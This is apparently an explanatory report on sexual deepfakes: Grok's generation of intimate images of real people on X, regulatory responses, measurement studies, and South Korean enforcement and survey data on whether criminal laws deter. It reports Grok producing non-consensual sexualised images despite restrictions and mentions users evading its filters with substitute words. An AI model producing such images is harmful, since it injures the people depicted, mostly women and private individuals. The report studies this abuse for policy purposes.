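The first restriction limited the feature to paying users, which reduced their number and made them easier to identify, but it did not forbid the abuse. According to Fontana and colleagues, a researcher named Lefkowitz audited 43 incidents and argued that X had turned the feature into a source of income without dealing with the risk. Lefkowitz also found that users got around the safeguards by replacing obvious words with substitutes.

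#### The legal levers

Governments did not need a new AI law to put pressure on X. They used existing powers over online platforms.

| Government | Legal lever | What it did in January 2026 | What X risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Duties on illegal content in the Online Safety Act | Ofcom opened an investigation into X | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Union | Duty of the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, in the Digital Services Act | The Commission opened a formal investigation into X | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
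| India | Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts only if they take due care | The IT ministry ordered X to remove unlawful images and report back within 72 hours | Loss of that shield |
| Indonesia | Rules that let the communications ministry block services carrying prohibited content | The ministry temporarily blocked Grok | Loss of access to users in the country |

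Indonesia's measure, the bluntest, took effect without a long investigation but also cut off people using Grok for harmless purposes. The British and European procedures are slower because regulators have to gather evidence and hear the company before they can fine it. X was only part of a much larger trade in fake intimate images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), which cites news of Ofcom's investigation, examines the online resources and people behind such images.

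India, Indonesia and Britain had all acted before X announced its technical measures on 14 January. The timing suggests that government pressure had some effect, which fits the copyright audit. But journalists and campaigners were criticising X at the same time, and the company may also have worried about its customers and advertisers, so the dates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

These measures were all directed at the company. Users who had asked for the pictures could in principle face charges under national law, but the English creation offence came into force too late to cover pictures from December and January. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so prosecutors could consider the older sharing offence, but a court would have to accept that the user who requested a picture had thereby shared it.

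The EU's ban on nudification systems did not yet exist, so the Commission relied on the Digital Services Act.

### What Grok produced after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured what was still happening on X about a month later. They first asked X for data under the Digital Services Act provision that gives researchers access to public information, but X refused. They then collected public conversations using ten accounts of their own, which visited Grok's replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

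The accounts collected just over two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model that can process both text and pictures flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have produced one. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526.

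In 57 of the confirmed cases, users wrote as if the picture showed themselves, so they may have consented. Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person in 3.05 per cent of the image conversations, or 2.94 per cent if these cases are excluded. The daily share was usually in the low single digits, and no single burst of abuse explains the total.

X had said in January that its technical measures would stop edits of this kind. Although three per cent of image conversations is a small share, and the confirmed cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of all the conversations collected, the study found more than 1,500 failures in a sample covering just over five weeks. Each was a public post about a particular person.

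The study does not show whether the January measures reduced the abuse, because it has no data from before them. The estimate of millions of images at the start is a total, not a share of conversations, so the rate could have fallen sharply to reach 3 per cent. The researchers also could not see private conversations with Grok or pictures that users or X had deleted before the analysis, so the full number of images was probably higher than the public sample suggests.

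#### Who the targets were

The AI model labelled 80.9 per cent of the people shown in the confirmed cases as looking feminine. In a test, these labels matched the researchers' own judgment 99.5 per cent of the time. About 86 per cent of the conversations targeted only one person.

The study classes 22.7 per cent of the targets as private individuals, and others as celebrities, politicians or content creators. These categories are much less certain, because the model's labels for a person's public role matched the researchers' only 52 per cent of the time, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. The results support the claim that ordinary people were among the targets, but not any exact share.

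#### How the images compare with legal definitions

The requests were often less direct than "remove her clothes". Users asked Grok to make an outfit more revealing in 60.4 per cent of the confirmed conversations, to put the person into sexualised clothing in 54.1 per cent, and to remove clothing or show more of the body in 42.2 per cent. In three-quarters of the conversations, users combined at least two kinds of request, such as a thinner fabric and a different pose.

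This makes the abuse hard to filter. A request to shorten a skirt or turn someone around can be harmless, and a system that checks only for explicit words would let it through. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original picture, the instruction and the result together before Grok posts anything.

The Delft study's 3 per cent is not a crime rate. The English offences would probably cover many of the pictures it counted, and the EU's nudification ban fewer, but the study could also count a picture that neither law covers, such as one of a politician in a bunny costume.

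Three of the researchers independently labelled a test sample of 200 conversations, and their agreement was substantial but not complete. They disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate and whether some showed a real person, which are two of the questions a court would have to answer.

#### A small group of frequent users

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who asked Grok for images. Most of these users appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine of them for a fifth.

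X could therefore have cut the public abuse considerably by suspending a few accounts, as its own policy requires for people who post non-consensual nudity. The suspended users could still have opened new accounts or moved to a nudification app, where researchers would not have seen them. Police would also find it easier to investigate nine frequent offenders than several hundred people who each made one picture, but the most active accounts may belong to people in countries where making or posting these images is not a crime.

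## Before-and-after comparisons, police records and surveys: whether criminal laws reduce the abuse

There is little evidence so far that criminal laws have reduced the number of sexual deepfakes. Activity on websites where people share or request them rose after the US House of Representatives passed a bill creating a federal offence. South Korean police solve about four in five of the deepfake cases they record, yet the country's media regulator is on course to receive more deepfakes for review in 2026 than in any earlier year. These figures don't prove that the laws failed, since nobody knows how many deepfakes people would have made otherwise.

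### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. It opened about a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake forum, and it closed on 5 May 2025 with a notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. The House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider to leave.

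In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single shock and measure what happened on three other sites. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025.

- Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes".
- Website B is an image-sharing site where users label their own posts. The relevant labels are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
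- 4chan is an anonymous message board. On its "Adult Requests" board, users ask one another to find or make sexual pictures.

The researchers withheld the names of the first two sites so as not to send them visitors.

#### How the comparison works

Simply comparing counts from before and after the shock could mislead, because traffic to a whole site may rise or fall for unrelated reasons. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a method called synthetic control to estimate how the deepfake sections would have developed without the shock.

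The method compares each deepfake section with a weighted average of the other pornographic categories on the same site. Let D be the number of deepfake posts in a week, and C₁, C₂ and so on the numbers of posts in the other categories. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They are set so that w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … is as close as possible to D in the weeks before the shock on 28 April. The same weighted average is then used to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been in each of the 23 weeks afterwards without the shock. The estimated effect is the difference between D and this average in those weeks.

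To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other categories, as if the shock had hit that one instead. If the deepfake section departs from its estimate more sharply than any other category does, chance is a less likely explanation.

| Site and section | Counted each week | Average gap from the estimate | Rank among the categories tested |
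|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

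The gaps on Website A and 4chan are large. Website A's deepfake section received roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, and 4chan's request board about 10,000.

The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and judged that 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

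Users moving from MrDeepfakes may explain some of Website A's growth, but probably not all of it. MrDeepfakes collected about 48,700 posts in some seven years, or around 130 a week, while Website A alone gained more than 700 posts a week. Migration could account for all of those posts only if MrDeepfakes had been more than five times busier at the end than on average.

#### Other explanations for the rise

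The two events may have had opposite effects. Losing a major site could push users to its rivals while the new law deterred some of them, and the total on the rivals could still rise. The study cannot separate these effects, so the law may still have deterred some people.

The study also covers a law that had barely begun to operate. The criminal offence took effect when Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, three weeks after the date the researchers chose for the shock. The platforms' duty to remove pictures began a year later, well after the researchers had stopped counting. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites, although their appendix qualifies this. Website A appears to ignore all removal requests, and its infrastructure points to Belize. Website B lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material,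 and it seems to comply. 4chan also accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway.

The timing also raises doubts. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. British rules may have played a part, because sites had to complete a risk assessment under the Online Safety Act by 16 March. When the researchers moved the start date in their analysis back to that deadline, the average gap between actual and estimated posts hardly changed. They could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one or responding to something else. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlapped with the vote. The comparison also included only ten boards, so any one of them had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck.

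Image generators were also improving and attracting new users throughout 2025, which would increase posts in an AI category without affecting ordinary pornography. A comparison based on ordinary pornography cannot rule out this simpler explanation. Website B's "AI-generated" label does not require the picture to show a real person. The "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like somebody else, is closer to the definition of a sexual deepfake, and the researchers found no significant change there. They acknowledge that users may just have switched labels.

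Even so, this is decent evidence that the vote and the closure did not shrink the trade on these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this with 2018, when two large sex-advertising sites shut down shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements on offshore sites had increased. Their data end too early to show whether the American deepfake offence works once people see others convicted under it.

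### South Korea's cases, from report to court

South Korea made creating sexual deepfakes an offence in 2020 and has enforced the law energetically since the Telegram scandal of August 2024. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports police results for the twelve months from November 2024, the first year after the legislature widened the offence. The deepfake figures include images of children.

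| Stage | Sexual deepfakes | All online sexual crime |
|---|---|---|
| Cases recorded | 1,827 | 4,413 |
| Cases solved | 1,462 (80% of cases) | 3,411 (77% of cases) |
| Suspects | 1,438 | 3,557 |
| Suspects in custody | No separate figure | 221 (6% of suspects) |

Police detained only a small minority of these suspects, though English-language reports often describe them all as "arrested". In these figures, a "solved" case is one in which police found a suspect. For every 100 deepfake cases, police solved 80 and found 79 suspects.

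The police totals stop at that point, so they allow only a rough upper limit on the conviction rate. ABC News reported that police had detained 506 suspects in 2024 by that autumn. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 78 of them, or 15 per cent, were too young for criminal liability. If the share was similar in the following year, about 1,220 of the 1,438 suspects were old enough for a criminal court to convict. If prosecutors charged all of them and won every trial, that would be 67 people convicted for every 100 cases. The true figure must be lower, because many older teenagers go through the juvenile system instead.

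Some court figures are available for a related crime, producing sexual material of children, though they cover real images as well as deepfakes. The 이데일리 newspaper report *N번방 후 성착취물 제작 재판 9배↑…법원 처벌은 ‘솜방망이’* (2026) found that the number of defendants on trial for this crime had grown nearly tenfold since 2020, while the proportion sent to prison had fallen. The minimum sentence is five years, but judges often halved it, which allowed them to suspend the sentence.

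Sentences for deepfakes vary widely. A postgraduate student received 18 months for making 1,141 deepfakes of seven people in the same laboratory, according to 서울신문's *대학원 연구실 동료들 얼굴로 딥페이크 성 착취물 1141개 만든 중국인 유학생* (2026). OECD's *Deepfake Creator Jailed for AI-Generated Sexual Content Targeting K-pop Group aespa* (2026) records a sentence of two and a half years for making and selling videos of two members of the group. A graduate received ten years for deepfakes of more than 60 women and girls, according to Daum's *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*. Some victims in that case were minors, and the court applied the stricter law on sexual abuse of children.

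#### First cases elsewhere

The evidence from England and Wales, the United States and Australia so far consists of individual cases. In April 2025, before Parliament's offence of creating sexual deepfakes took effect, a court in Essex sentenced a man to five years for harassment and for sharing deepfakes of women he knew. That offence is only ten months old, so any conviction rate for creating deepfakes would be provisional.

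The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came in 2026, when a man in Ohio pleaded guilty. In one of Australia's best-known cases, the country's online safety regulator sued a man who had posted deepfakes of Australian women on MrDeepfakes. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a civil penalty of A$343,500, which did not give him a criminal record.

### Why reports can rise without more abuse

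The number of reports depends on how many people discover a deepfake, recognise it as a crime and decide to tell the police. In South Korea, for example, police began a special crackdown on 28 August 2024, days after the scandal broke. Reports rose from 1.85 a day to 12.66, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The number of people making deepfakes can hardly have grown sevenfold in a few weeks, but victims had seen the news and many had gone looking for pictures of themselves.

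The Korea Times reported that the daily average reached 17.57 cases in the second week of September and fell to 2.86 by late October. This fall can't be credited to the wider offence, which took effect on 16 October, because a wave of people reporting old pictures would have subsided anyway. Police recorded an average of about five cases a day over the following year, well below the peak but well above the level before the scandal.

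Some of the increase was probably real. OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) gives 297 reported cases for January to July 2024 and 180 for all of 2023, so the monthly rate had nearly tripled before the August publicity.

Changing the law can also raise the number of recorded cases. Since October 2024, South Korean police have been able to record a case against someone who only watched or kept a sexual deepfake. More victims also seek help once they learn that a support service exists. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help from the national centre for digital sex crimes in 2025, nearly 30 times as many as seven years earlier, when the centre had just begun to collect figures.

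Two official series can point in different directions. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's foundation in Gyeonggi province, reproduces both. Police reports of deepfake crimes rose from 156 in 2021 to 180 in 2023, while offences in the national crime statistics fell from 259 to 168. Both rose sharply in 2024, to 964 and 550. The national statistics include threats to share, which may explain part of the difference. Whether the 2020 law appeared to be working by 2023 therefore depends on which series one uses.

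#### The regulator's count

South Korea's media regulator counts deepfake videos that it receives for review. Because it counts videos, not complaints to the police, its figures depend less on whether a victim is willing to start a criminal case. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives this series:

| Period | Videos received for review |
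|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

In 2025, the first full year of the wider offence, the count fell by almost a third, which is the figure that best supports the case for deterrence. But the count rose again in 2026, and at the pace of the first eight months it would reach about 26,000 by the end of the year.

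The new law may have deterred people until the fear of arrest wore off. Alternatively, the scandal may have inflated the 2024 figures, after which the long-term trend resumed. The law may also have had a real deterrent effect that better tools cancelled out. Unlike the American study, these figures have no comparison group, and one prolific offender can distort them. The student with seven colleagues, for example, alone made over a thousand deepfakes.

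### What stops a case

Police had not found a suspect in one in five of South Korea's recorded deepfake cases by the end of the year. The first problem is usually connecting a username to a person. For this, police need subscriber details, an IP address or a payment record, which a company normally holds. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58 per cent.

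People who make or host sexual deepfakes anonymously can sometimes be identified. Reporters at CBC News and the investigative group Bellingcat linked a Canadian pharmacist to the running of MrDeepfakes, and Italian police found the man accused over the Meloni videos. But such investigations take time, and most victims are less prominent than Meloni and may not get the same attention.

Sites and tools abroad cause a further difficulty. An official at the South Korean regulator told Jung that foreign sites rarely comply with removal requests and that there is no practical way to compel them. The regulator then asks internet providers to block the page in South Korea, but it stays online elsewhere. Police want South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, which helps countries obtain electronic evidence from one another. The Council invited South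 Korea to join in 2023, but it still hasn't. 백 and 박 report that 81 countries had ratified the treaty by November 2025. Joining would help police obtain evidence from companies in those countries, but not records that a company never kept.

Whether someone used an online nudification tool or ran a model on their own computer greatly affects how police can prove who made a picture. With an online tool, the best evidence is often on the company's servers, which may hold the original photograph, the instruction, the result, the time and the account that paid for it. If the company deletes these records after a day, or the police do not learn its name, investigators have only the finished picture. A person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such records, so the police must find the computer.

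Private creation is the hardest to detect. Seoul police officers worked for more than two years alongside a colleague who was allegedly making deepfakes of people he knew. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he is suspected of making more than 400, and that investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession in total. The case began with an undercover investigation of a Telegram chat room by Busan police. He is also accused of distributing pictures, and if he had kept them all to himself, the undercover officers would have had no reason to notice him.

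Private pictures are sometimes discovered. Korean Law Demystified's *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough* (2026) describes two civil judgments that awarded damages for deepfakes without proof that the makers had shared them. In one case, a man had used a Telegram bot in mid-2024 to make eight videos with the victim's face, when South Korea's creation offence still required an intention to distribute. The courts accepted that living with the risk of exposure was itself an injury, which supports McGlynn's view that creation can do harm before any leak. But victims can bring such a claim only once they know about the picture.

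### What victims and the public report

Surveys can reach some of the people missing from police records. Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). The polling firm YouGov recruited at least 1,600 people in each country, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

Of the respondents, 2.2 per cent said that they had been victims of deepfake pornography. In overlapping groups, about 1.2 per cent said someone had made it, 1.3 per cent that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2 per cent that someone had threatened to do so. Separately, 1.8 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such material.

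The reported rates were highest in Australia (3.7 per cent) and South Korea (3.1 per cent), which both already had some criminal law on the subject. Umbach and colleagues take this as a sign that laws are "not a panacea". Their caution is reasonable, but the comparison cannot show that the laws had no effect. Countries with more abuse may legislate sooner, and victims may be more likely to recognise abuse when the law names it. South Korea's offence was also narrower in 2023 than it is now.

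The survey also covered only videos, so it missed the still images that nudification apps produce. It predates many of today's tools and could count only victims who knew about the abuse. The true rate in 2026 is probably higher, but it can't be determined from these figures.

Unexpectedly, men were more likely than women to report being victims, and about twice as likely to report that someone had made a deepfake of them. Yet South Korea's national centre helped 1,807 people over deepfakes in 2024, and 97 per cent of them were women or girls, according to 백 and 박. Both findings can be accurate. Blackmailers often target men and may never post the picture, whereas the support centre mainly helps people find and delete pictures already online. Women may also be less likely to discover a deepfake that someone made for his own use.

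#### How many victims report it

The same survey covered image-based sexual abuse in general, including real pictures. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 22.6 per cent of respondents had experienced some form of it. Of these, 38.8 per cent had reported it, 14.3 per cent had told somebody without reporting it, and 30.9 per cent had told nobody. The rest did not answer.

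"Reported" here includes using a platform's own form, so the share who went to the police must be smaller. Even if 39 per cent of South Korean deepfake victims went to the police and police solved 80 per cent of those cases, they would find a suspect for about 31 of every 100 victims who knew what had happened to them. This is only an illustration, because it combines an international survey with one country's police figures, but it gives a better idea of an offender's risk than the 80 per cent does.

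#### Whether people know the law

Only 28 per cent of respondents in the ten countries knew at least a little about deepfake pornography in 2023. Umbach and colleagues infer that even fewer knew the law on it. They did not test this directly, but some respondents wrote that they had no idea whether their country had any penalties.

That has probably changed in South Korea. An education ministry survey after the 2024 scandal found that 97 per cent of pupils had heard of the deepfake cases in schools, according to 백 and 박, who conclude that young people know such acts are wrong and criminal. But a Seoul police investigator told Jung about young suspects who had treated the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence. Pupils may well know that making a deepfake is illegal but consider it minor, like copying a film. If so, repeating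 that it is a crime will not achieve much.

### Deterrence and other reasons for an offence

A criminal law deters people if they know about it and expect the authorities to enforce it. Umbach and colleagues argue that neither condition held in the countries they studied, because few people knew about the subject and very few offenders had faced prosecution. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. On that view, South Korea's undercover work and specialist police teams were more important than raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven.

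Even if an offence is a weak deterrent, supporters can point out that it also gives police grounds to act. Police usually cannot search a phone or demand a company's records unless they suspect a crime. South Korea's 2024 reforms also allowed undercover investigations where the victims are adults, which had previously been possible only where the victims were children. Victims would gain much less from an offence passed without such powers.

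A conviction can also stop a particular offender, even if it deters no one else. The seven colleagues in the laboratory are safer once the student who targeted them is in prison, even if the national total does not fall. Where a few people are responsible for much of the abuse, as with Grok on X, a few convictions could protect many people.

Platforms' duties in Britain depend on the criminal law, so the argument that an offence helps victims get pictures removed is stronger there than in the United States, where the removal rule does not depend on criminal law. Financial News reports that South Korean police asked the media regulator to delete or block 36,135 illegal videos during their year-long crackdown, though some were real recordings rather than deepfakes.

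The last argument for criminal laws is that they state a norm. Umbach and colleagues accept that legislation can do this but warn against expecting it to change society alone. Most people already condemn making and sharing sexual deepfakes. *Violation of my body*, a survey of 315 Americans by Brigham, Wei and colleagues, found strong opposition to both, but some respondents thought seeking out such material was more acceptable. Similarly, in every country in the ten-country survey, respondents considered watching deepfakes the least deserving of punishment, and men judged all the acts more leniently than women did.

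So a law against creating or sharing sexual deepfakes mostly reflects what people already believe. A law against viewing them, such as South Korea's, could change more people's minds but may also have less public support. None of these surveys measured attitudes before and after a new offence was introduced, which would be the obvious way to test whether the law changes them.

These benefits have to be weighed against the harm prosecution does to the accused, many of whom are very young. Teenagers made up nearly half of the suspects in South Korea's crackdown on online sexual crime. The case for prosecuting an adult who sells deepfakes or torments a colleague is strong even if it deters nobody else, but for a 14-year-old who made one picture and deleted it when asked, the case depends much more on deterrence, which is the benefit with the least evidence.
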